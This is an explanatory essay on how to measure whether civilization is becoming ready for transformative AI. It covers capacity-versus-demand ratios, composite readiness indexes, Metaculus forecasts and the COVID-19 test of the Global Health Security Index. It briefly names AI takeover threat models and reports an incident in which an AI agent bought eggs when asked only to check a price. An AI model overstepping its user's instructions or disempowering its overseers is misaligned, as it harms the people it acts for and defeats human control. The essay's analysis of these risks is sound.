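# Measuring Whether Civilization Is Becoming More Ready for Transformative AI

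## What it means for a civilization to be ready for transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A civilization's readiness for it is how well its institutions and defences can handle the problems AI brings, given the size and speed of those problems. Governments, hospitals, treaties and software defences contribute to that ability, and most of them took shape when technology changed more slowly. Some people want to slow AI down to give institutions time to prepare, while others doubt that institutions would use the time.

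### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016 to explain which AI work it funds. It later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounded like the much-discussed "fourth industrial revolution". The term is meant to invite comparison with changes that remade how nearly everyone lived and worked. Even so, the threshold is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it remains far from obvious what would count as change on that scale.

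Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what an AI system can do. AGI matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, while superintelligence, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it, is vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, stresses that transformative AI is instead defined by its effects. This difference matters for measuring readiness because a laboratory can test a system's abilities before release, but nobody can confirm a social transformation until it is well under way, when most of the time for preparing has gone.

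As of late 2026, AI systems do original research in some fields. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. He said the system had a complete proof by the third day and that proof-checking software accepted every step. AI has not yet changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

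### Capacity against demand

Measuring readiness requires comparing the capacity a society has, such as its inspectors, laboratories and treaties, with the capacity that AI at its present level requires, so counting the first alone is not enough. If C is the existing capacity and D is the required capacity, readiness is the ratio C/D, and the readiness gap is the shortfall, D − C.

A society can become more capable but less ready for transformative AI if the demands on it grow faster than its capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator can examine 100 AI systems a year and that 100 systems a year need examining. The regulator's capacity grows by 5% a year, which is respectable for a public body, but demand grows by 50% a year. After three years, the regulator can examine about 116 systems a year, but about 338 need examining, so it can meet only about a third of the demand.

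Readiness rises only while capacity grows faster than demand, so a mild slowdown in AI may not be enough. If demand grew by 20% a year instead of 50%, the ratio would still fall to about two thirds of its starting value after three years. If demand stood still for those three years, the ratio would rise by 16%, provided the regulator kept improving without the pressure of rising demand. A regulator that began with three times the capacity it needed could go through the original decline and still have just enough at the end. A falling ratio is therefore a warning, but judging how near the danger is also requires an estimate of the ratio's level.

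Real capacity can't be measured in one unit, because a surplus of vaccine factories can't make up for a shortage of inspectors. C and D also aren't independent. AI can do some of the inspecting, so the same progress that raises demand can also raise capacity. One of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists about readiness is how much AI progress will raise capacity.

"Readiness" also covers three different abilities: preventing harm, absorbing harm that nobody prevented, and making good collective choices under time pressure. For an engineered virus, prevention means catching the would-be attacker or keeping the materials out of reach. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse suggest ways to absorb an outbreak, including germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment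 and systems for tracking new pathogens. Even once a vaccine exists, a country must decide to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A single score that adds the three abilities together can rise while the weakest one declines.

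### A century in a decade

To explain why demand would grow so much faster than capacity, MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a thought experiment in which everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives by 1935. On this timeline, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

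If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But when technology advances ten times faster, people do not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and elections and budgets stay on the same schedule, so D in the ratio accelerates and C does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the experiment, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

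Their case that something like this will happen rests on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by at most about 4% a year. By their early-2025 estimates, the efficiency of running AI at a given level of ability improves roughly tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these allow AI research effort to grow about 25-fold a year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate.

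More research effort does not bring proportionately more progress, because the easy discoveries go first and because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. They set the exponent λ, which accounts for duplicated research, at 0.75, and β, which accounts for the growing difficulty of new discoveries, at 2.4. With these values, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year after it reaches parity with human effort, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, and the model yields more than 300 years' worth of progress.

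Physical experiments are the weak point in this argument, because drug trials can't be rushed and laboratory space is limited. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for this and still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They also report a more pessimistic model, from Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase speeds up progress only a little more than tenfold, before accounting for discoveries getting harder, and they acknowledge that the case is then no longer clear. But the exact multiple matters less for readiness than it may seem, because even a threefold acceleration would leave institutions behind if they kept to their old pace.

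### The challenges, and why some cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how we handle it would change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between human extinction and an ideally cooperative civilization. They sort the grand challenges they foresee into ten groups.

| Challenge | What it could involve |
|---|---|
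| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own disempower people |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, drone swarms, much larger nuclear arsenals |
| Concentration of power | Loyal automated armies let a few people seize or keep a state |
| Value lock-in | Surveillance and permanently loyal AI entrench a regime's views |
| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for what AI agents do; the welfare and rights of AI that may be conscious |
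| Space governance | Early claimants secure resources beyond Earth |
| New competitive pressures | Rivals gain by cutting corners on safety, or by blackmail |
| Epistemic disruption | Mass persuasion, or a public that stops listening even to good arguments |
| Abundance | Great new wealth that societies may share, hoard or fail to create |
| Unknown unknowns | Technologies and ideas that nobody has yet imagined |

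Much of this is not about AI itself, just as most of the troubles of the industrial revolution were not about steam engines. Even a regulator that could certify every AI model perfectly would not address most of the items in the table.

One objection to preparing for all of these challenges now is that alignment is the only preparation worth making. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. According to this objection, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other challenges irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them better than anyone can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the argument. They agree that searching by hand for new drugs just before AI transforms drug discovery achieves little, and they would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

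They deny that the argument holds generally, because some challenges come too early. A group could use AI of middling ability to seize a government, and would then control any superintelligence developed afterwards. Other challenges can be solved only for a limited time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, so a precedent set shortly before an acceleration may govern what follows it. Treaties take years to negotiate and officials serve fixed terms, even when they have very capable advisers. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival powers might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's later resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

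That last argument is attractive but fragile, because it works only if each side believes the other will keep its word after winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it is very hard to make such commitments credible, though they hope AI could help. The argument from time lags seems stronger, because it depends only on the assumption that humans will keep making the important decisions.

They therefore want governments to let civil servants use the best AI models on sensitive work, which officials in the US and UK could not easily do in early 2025. They also want AI tools for forecasting and for checking arguments to be in wide use before the acceleration begins. Finally, they suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark its start, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Such a trigger would be useful only if someone could measure it and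 others accepted the measurement.

### Three security factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the challenges a civilization would face. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, has focused on what handling them involves, mainly for the danger that people lose control of AI. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes the "problem profile", which is how hard the technical problem turns out to be, from the "competence profile", which is the range of problems a civilization would survive. The chance of avoiding failure is the probability of facing each possible problem times the probability of handling it, summed over all of them. Greater competence can therefore improve the odds even if it doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case.

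Carlsmith's model of competence has two moving lines. One marks the most powerful AI that a developer has built or deployed, and the other marks the most powerful AI that the developer could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the former below the latter, and three "security factors" serve it:

- Safety progress raises the safe limit. It includes better control over what AI systems want and do, and also the hardening of the outside world against attack.
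- Risk evaluation locates both lines and forecasts where the next step will lead, through tests for dangerous abilities and through a better science of AI.
- Capability restraint means steering, slowing or stopping development when going on would cross the limit.

Carlsmith compares developing transformative AI to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on its walls. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. An explorer who has an excellent lamp but no flashlight is in danger, as is one who sees the slime but cannot stop walking.

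The cave comparison fails when there are several developers. Each has its own limit and its own estimate of that limit, and one careless developer can endanger the careful ones. The factors therefore depend partly on the whole civilization, through shared research, common tests, norms and enforcement. Carlsmith describes a general "backdrop capacity" that underlies them, which covers the quality of public institutions, the state of public knowledge and the ability to settle conflicts. It includes state capacity and international coordination, which matter to AI safety even where nobody built them with AI in mind.

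Capability restraint differs from the other items on the list because it acts on the demand side of the ratio. The technical difficulty of alignment may be fixed by nature, as Carlsmith holds, but people can partly choose how fast the world encounters it. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith separates having the option to slow down from using it. He calls creating that option "building the brakes" and finds the case for it quite strong, but he treats using the brakes as a harder question that depends on who controls them and what rivals do.

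### Two kinds of danger

Whether delay makes the world safer depends on how the danger changes with time. *State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum reference entry, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. The entry gives the example of a large asteroid impact, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk, or transition risk, comes with passing from one condition to another, as in the first deployment of superintelligence. It does not generally grow with the wait, so it is not in itself a reason to hurry or to postpone.

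Delay can therefore raise or lower total risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a later superintelligence leaves more time for alignment research, which lowers the transition risk, but also more time for state risks from nature and other technologies to accumulate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that state risk is 0.2% a year. A ten-year delay then adds about 2 percentage points of risk, so on safety grounds alone it is worthwhile only if it lowers the transition risk by more than that. The annual risk can also change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that once any risky technology exists, further progress can lower the danger by bringing protective inventions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for safety.

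AI adds both state risks and transition risks. A model that helps criminals hack hospitals creates a state risk that lasts from the day the model becomes available until the hospitals improve their defences. Handing important decisions to a system much cleverer than its overseers creates a transition risk. Readiness can reduce either kind of risk, but a society might be improving quickly at handling one and hardly at all at handling the other.

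"Extra time" could also mean either a later start or a slower passage through the most dangerous stretch, and these may conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, consider starting the acceleration sooner to make its peak less steep. Much of the dispute over slowing AI therefore depends on whether the world's capacity has been growing faster or slower than the demands AI places on it, and whether the world would use more time to build capacity or its existing defences would decay in the meantime. Evidence can at least partly answer both questions.

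## How a readiness index is built

A composite index is a single score built from several indicators, which are quantities that can be observed repeatedly and used as evidence. Its makers choose the indicators, scale them to a common range, then weight and combine them. Each step requires judgement, so two careful teams working from the same facts can reach opposite conclusions about whether readiness is rising.

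### Choosing and scaling the indicators

Indicators differ in how directly they measure what matters. Inputs are the resources and rules that a society provides, such as budgets and laws. Outputs are what institutions do with them, such as inspections. Outcomes are the results in the world, especially the harm avoided.

Recent American laws illustrate the difference between inputs, outputs and outcomes. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the commitments in it are legally binding, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires the leading companies to submit their frameworks to annual independent audits, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Each law is an input and each completed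 audit is an output. The outcome would be a catastrophe averted because an auditor found a fault, but nobody can count averted catastrophes. Several years without one could be due to good defences or luck. Most indexes therefore rely on inputs and outputs and assume that these lead to outcomes. An emergency can test that assumption, as COVID-19 did for the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' preparedness for epidemics.

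Even an indicator that seems close to outcomes can be hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that AI incidents in an OECD database rose almost 50% between April and October. The rise could mean more harm, or just more people using AI. It could also mean better reporting, which would be a good sign. The article's examples include an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had asked only for a price check. A tally that counts such a purchase and a death as one incident each is a poor measure of harm.

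Indicators come in different units, so the next step is to put them on one scale. The usual method is min-max scaling:

scaled score = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the observed value, and x_min and x_max are the values that score 0 and 1. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, sets these at 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, so a country with a life expectancy of 52.5 years scores 0.5. Where a lower value is better, index makers subtract the result from 1.

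Many rankings take the end points of their scales from the worst and best countries in each year's data. If every country then doubled its number of AI inspectors, every score would stay the same. Such an index can rank countries, but it can't show whether the world is improving. Fixed end points can show this, but a score can still rise when readiness hasn't improved. On a fixed scale from 0 to 200 examinations a year, the score of the imaginary regulator in the previous section would rise from 0.5 to 0.58 over the three years, although by the end it could meet only a third of the demand. An index of readiness, as opposed to capacity, has to scale the share of demand met, and few indexes attempt this because demand is much harder to estimate.

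### Why the combining rule matters

Suppose that a country has five scaled scores, s₁ to s₅, with weights w₁ to w₅ that add up to 1. Three rules for combining them are common:

- arithmetic mean = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅
- geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × s₅^w₅
- minimum = the lowest of the five scores

In this example, five components have equal weights. Four score 0.8 and the fifth scores 0.1. The table shows the result under each rule, then the effect of adding 0.1 in two different places.

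| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| One strong component rises to 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| The weak component rises to 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.2 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a government gains as much by improving a strong component as by improving a weak one by the same amount. This is reasonable when the components can substitute for one another, as two sources of funding can. The geometric mean fits components that substitute only in part, because it rewards improving the weak component more. The Human Development Index changed from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that high income could no longer fully make up for short lives. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If the weak component scored 0.01 instead of 0.1, the mean would drop from 0.53 to 0.33, even though the 0.09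 difference in that component's score may be only measurement error.

Using the lowest score as the index makes sense when the weakest part determines the outcome. An attacker who can choose where to strike will choose the worst-defended place, so the strength of the other defences hardly matters. Many responses to danger also fail if any one step fails. Stopping an outbreak, for example, requires detecting it, deciding what to do and delivering the countermeasures. If the five scores, four of 0.8 and one of 0.1, were the independent probabilities that each step works, the whole response would work only about 4% of the time (0.8⁴ × 0.1), so even the minimum score of 10% would be too high. But if they were the probabilities that each of five independent backups works, and any one backup were enough, the protection would hold more than 99.8% of the time.

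No single rule for combining scores is right for readiness in general, because the right rule depends on how the defences against each threat are connected, which the scores don't show. Taking the minimum can also mislead, since the lowest of several uncertain scores is often the one that somebody measured badly. A sensible practice is to use a strict rule within each threat, where the steps form a chain, and to publish the component scores next to any total.

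### The Metaculus AGI Readiness Index

The best-known attempt to measure readiness for AGI uses forecasts instead of national statistics. In November 2024, Metaculus, a platform where people estimate the probabilities of future events, held a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, to design what became its *AGI Readiness Index*. According to *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025), participants were told to assume that AGI arrives in 2030 and to imagine that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before then. They spent the rest of the session debating the questions and making them precise. Each participant then distributed ten points among the questions, and eight questions received the most points.

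Two items tied for the greatest weight. The first was legislation requiring third-party auditing, transparency and compliance with responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which developers set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. The second was a public list of AI safety incidents. Both items concern inputs and outputs. The California and Illinois laws together cover much of the first item, but only at state level, so whether they count depends on how the question defines legislation.

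The index runs from −100 to 100 and is a weighted average of its questions. Each weight has a direction, because "yes" is the worse outcome for some questions. The announcement included a picture of a finished index, but Hickman states that its data were fake and only illustrative. Metaculus still lists the index, now called the AGI 2030 Readiness Index, with eight questions.

Forecasts on some of the questions are pessimistic. In Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab*, 51 forecasters put the chance that every lab will be collaborating with another on safety research as of 1 January 2030 at 11%. sandman (2025), a Metaculus user, asked in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* whether some developer would skip outside testing for dangerous capabilities. The forecast was 60% around October 2025 and later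 75%. Metaculus also planned a question on a global treaty for sharing the benefits of AI, but related questions give little reason to expect one. AABoyles (2020) had asked in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* whether a company would promise by 2025 to share extreme profits, and none did. The forecast for any global mechanism to distribute the benefits before 2030 stood at 0.5%.

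One simple formula for converting a probability p of good news to the index's scale is 100 × (2p − 1), which gives certain success a score of 100 and an even chance a score of 0. On this conversion, collaboration between labs scores −78, universal third-party evaluation −50 and benefit-sharing −99, for an equally weighted average of about −76. This average is only illustrative, because Metaculus' own figure depends on all eight questions and their weights. A strongly negative value means forecasters expect most of the listed safeguards to be missing.

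An index of this kind tracks expectations. Hickman calls its value, in some sense, a forecast of what the index will be once every question has resolved. If a legislature passed a law that forecasters already thought 95% likely, the item would rise only from 90 to 100, even though the country previously had no such law. The shift on third-party evaluation from 60% to 75% would take 30 points off that item without any change in how companies test their models today. A falling index is therefore evidence that informed people have become more pessimistic about 2030, and only indirect evidence that readiness has declined.

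Hickman notes that participants would waste an oracle question if they thought they already knew the answer. The oracle prompt thus filters out safeguards that everyone expects to exist and those that everyone expects to be absent, leaving the contested part of readiness, so a value of zero can't be read as "half ready". Participants also wanted independent questions, yet third-party checking appears both in the legislative item and in the question about releases in 2029. A single development could move both, which gives it more influence than either weight suggests.

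Fixing the date also has a drawback, because AGI could arrive first. The evaluation question is scheduled to resolve on 15 January 2030, and the collaboration question concerns 1 January 2030. In mid-2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, which suits the premise well, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. If AGI arrives at the early end of that range, several of the questions will describe the world after AGI instead of its readiness beforehand.

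### Choosing questions by how much they would teach

Hickman also helped develop a more rigorous way of picking questions. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the questions whose answers would most change a forecast about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, at least 10% likely, that would significantly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts.

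The resulting score, the "value of information", is how much a person expects learning the answer to change their belief. The official metric is more elaborate, but a simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10%. Event A has only a 1% chance of happening. It would raise the estimate to 60% if it happened and lower it to about 9.5% if it didn't, so the expected change is about one percentage point. Event B has a 50% chance of happening, and would move the estimate to 15% if it happened and to 5% if it didn't, so the expected change is five points. B is therefore a much better question to ask about, even though A would change the estimate far more if it happened.

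McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven but not significant. The exact ratios deserve little trust because they come from eight forecasters making hurried judgements about remote events. It is easier to believe that popular questions are poor guides to risk, since people mostly forecast what interests them.

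The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It reached 6.34% of the maximum possible value of information, while the best of the popular questions, on whether an effort to align superintelligence would succeed, reached 0.28%. This is awkward for measuring readiness, because the most informative event is a disaster that readiness was supposed to prevent. The superforecasters generally gave more weight to concrete harms, while the experts, who were much more worried about AI to begin with, also valued questions about whether alignment had worked. Even a quantitative method of choosing indicators therefore depends on whose beliefs it is meant to change.

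Hickman allows for Metaculus's weights to be based on value of information, but says they can also be entirely "vibes-based", and gives speed as the reason for the lighter method. McCaslin and colleagues agree that their method takes a great deal of labour. A bigger problem is that value of information needs a sharply defined final question, such as extinction by 2100, while a readiness index is meant to work without one. Value of information also differs from importance. Learning that no benefit-sharing mechanism exists would hardly change the views of anyone who already put its chance at 0.5%, so the item would get almost no weight, however much its absence mattered. Value of information is a good way to decide which questions to watch, but a readiness score must also include the gaps that everybody already knows about.

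### Readiness to adopt AI and readiness for its dangers

Governments are more likely to quote a different kind of index, which mostly measures whether a country can benefit from AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, released in 2024, covers 174 economies and four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore, Denmark and the United States ranked highest. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, originally measured how well governments could use AI in public services. Its 2025 edition covers 195 governments.

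These are reasonable measures of what they were built for. A country with fast networks and skilled programmers will probably get more out of AI than one without them. Some of the same assets also help with safety, since a government that can't hire engineers can't examine models either. But a state that runs its hospitals, benefits and power grid on AI has more to defend than one that has barely adopted it, so a high score may come with a wider readiness gap.

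The Global Index for AI Safety, which the Beijing researcher Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to the subject. It compares 40 countries on matters such as safety institutions, governance rules, safety research and preparation for existential risk. Most of these are still inputs. Like the other two, it is also limited by scoring countries one at a time. Averaging those scores would not measure the world's readiness, because a weakness in a country that hosts most of the frontier developers matters far more than the same weakness in a country that hosts none. Agreements between countries also don't belong in any one country's score.

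### Three ways an index misleads

Weights are the easiest part of an index to criticize, because no fact makes one set correct. How much this matters depends on how much the component scores differ. If all five score about 0.7, any weights give about 0.7. In the earlier example, raising the weak component's share from a fifth to a half lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.66 to 0.45. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they are also a choice, and splitting one component into two doubles its weight relative to each of the others. Hickman hoped that readers would disagree with the Metaculus weights. The useful response is to recompute the index under many plausible sets of weights and trust only the trends that appear under most of them.

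Changes of method are a bigger obstacle to telling whether readiness has risen or fallen. Makers have good reasons to revise an index, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. But a revision can change a government's score even if the government has done nothing, as may have happened in 2025, when Oxford Insights replaced the three pillars of its earlier editions with six. The effect can be large. Suppose that seven equally weighted questions averaged −20 and that the makers then added an eighth, on benefit-sharing, at −99. The index would fall to about −30. Makers can keep scores comparable by recalculating past years with the new method or by publishing both versions for a time. If they do neither, scores from before a revision can't be reliably compared with those after it.

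The last fault appears once an index becomes influential. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking is the standard example. Governments competed to climb it, some by changing the particular rules it scored, and the Bank abandoned it in 2021 after investigations found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China.

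Indicators of AI readiness can be gamed in similar ways. Two labs might count as collaborating on safety after one small joint project. A developer could satisfy a requirement for outside evaluation by giving a friendly evaluator two days with the model. The Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, and the Californian law binds companies to what they have promised, so in both states the safest way to keep a clean record is to promise less. An index that counted clean audits would then rise as the promises became weaker. A measure of how many serious faults auditors find and how quickly companies fix them would be harder to game, though a company could still choose a lax auditor.

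## Whether readiness scores predict performance: the test of COVID-19

No index of AI readiness has yet been tested by the kind of emergency it was designed for, but an index of epidemic readiness has. The first Global Health Security (GHS) Index appeared on 24 October 2019, about two months before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. It scored nearly every country, so researchers could later compare the scores with COVID-19 infections and deaths. The first comparisons suggested that preparedness made no difference or made outcomes worse. Later ones suggested that it helped, mainly because researchers had changed how they counted deaths.

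### Two scores for epidemic preparedness

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the GHS Index with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scores 195 countries on 140 questions in six categories: prevention, early detection, rapid response, health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and public confidence in government. A country's total, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of its six category scores.

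The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index with a score of 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. China was 51st with 48.2 and Equatorial Guinea last with 16.2, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020). The GHS Index's announcement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), did not claim that the top countries were ready. It reported an average score of 40.2 worldwide and only 51.9 among 60 high-income countries.

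The WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary review in which outside experts and a country's own officials assess 19 technical areas. The WHO introduced it in 2016, after countries' self-evaluations had given unsatisfactory results. It is meant to help a country find its gaps and track its own progress, but others have averaged the scores for the 19 areas into a "ReadyScore" and used it to compare countries.

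Before the pandemic, both kinds of score seemed to predict health outcomes. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that the share of deaths due to communicable disease fell by 4.8% for each 10-point rise in the GHS Index. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a finding that, for the capacities the JEE assesses, a 10% higher score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer outbreaks crossing borders between 2010 and 2016.

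### The first results pointed the wrong way

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE on a scale from −1 to 1. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with 10% more deaths.

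They also checked how quickly countries found their first case. Among the 26 countries that found one by 20 February 2020, the "most prepared" took a median of 26 days from the end of December and the "least prepared" took 27. Only two countries were in the "least prepared" group, so this comparison is weak, but the risk of importing the virus from China explained detection times much better than either score did. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, came to a similar conclusion for the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

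*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) provided a sharper test by comparing JEE scores with deaths from both ordinary communicable diseases and COVID-19 in the same 91 countries. After adjustment for age, access to health care and other factors, higher scores were associated with significantly fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. For COVID-19, higher scores were associated with more deaths three months into the pandemic and had no significant relationship with deaths at six or twelve months. The JEE therefore seemed to measure something real about how countries handle familiar diseases, but this did not carry over to a new virus.

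### Trust and corruption

The largest of the sceptical studies, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), appeared in *The Lancet* and covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. It used modelled estimates that correct for under-reporting, and it analysed separately how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. It adjusted infections for factors such as season, altitude and income, and fatality for factors such as age, obesity and smoking. It then compared the remaining differences between countries with measures of preparedness, health care and society.

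Scores on the GHS Index, the JEE and their components had no meaningful relationship with infections or the fatality rate. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low but had few infections and low fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption, though none of these factors predicted the fatality rate. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented 40.3%.

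The second figure is striking, but it depends heavily on the assumption that higher trust would itself reduce infections. Its uncertainty interval runs from 24% to 51%. Low trust between people is closely associated with inequality and corruption, so trust surveys may partly measure those. The background factors left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained. A causal effect is at least plausible, since trusting societies also had higher vaccine coverage where vaccines were widely available.

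### Counting the deaths that nobody recorded

Countries with good laboratories find more of their cases and record more of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. A 10% higher GHS score was associated with a 10.6% higher rate of recording deaths. Early studies that relied on reported deaths were therefore partly measuring how completely countries recorded them.

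These researchers corrected the death rates in two steps, and the table shows the results. Each figure is the difference in deaths associated with a 10% higher GHS score among countries of similar income.

| Measure of deaths | 100 days into each country's epidemic | 300 days in |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +3% | +9% |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths | −7% | −1% |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths and age | −16% | −10% |

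Only the bottom row gives much evidence of an effect, and its 300-day figure is borderline significant. Still, the direction reverses, and age accounts for much of the change because countries with high scores tend to have old populations, which COVID-19 hit hardest.

An earlier study makes the age adjustment explicit. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, started from excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number that normal years would bring. For each country they calculated a comparative mortality ratio (CMR):

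CMR = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country being compared. A country that would have had 10,000 deaths at American rates but had 5,000 has a ratio of 0.5. The correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths was 0.11 without the age adjustment and −0.39 with it. Among countries of similar income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

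This result is less secure than it looks. Several of the study's authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index. Ledesma and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.0009 because they tested 57 relationships, and the income-adjusted result for the overall index (p = 0.0015) does not meet it. More seriously, the relationship disappeared when they replaced their main source of excess deaths, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), with estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Most of those countries lack reliable death records, so all three sources use statistical models there. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two rely too much on reported deaths. They may be right, but the evidence for a protective effect would then depend on modeled deaths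 in countries with poor records.

### Why the studies still disagree

Under-reporting can't explain why Bollyky's group found no benefit and Ledesma's did, because both used IHME estimates and adjusted for age and income. The choice of outcome may explain some of the difference. Deaths per head equal infections per head multiplied by the fatality rate, so small benefits in each could be missed when tested separately but detected in deaths per head. However, the 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues also found that a 10% higher GHS score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections after 100 days and 9.1% fewer after 300.

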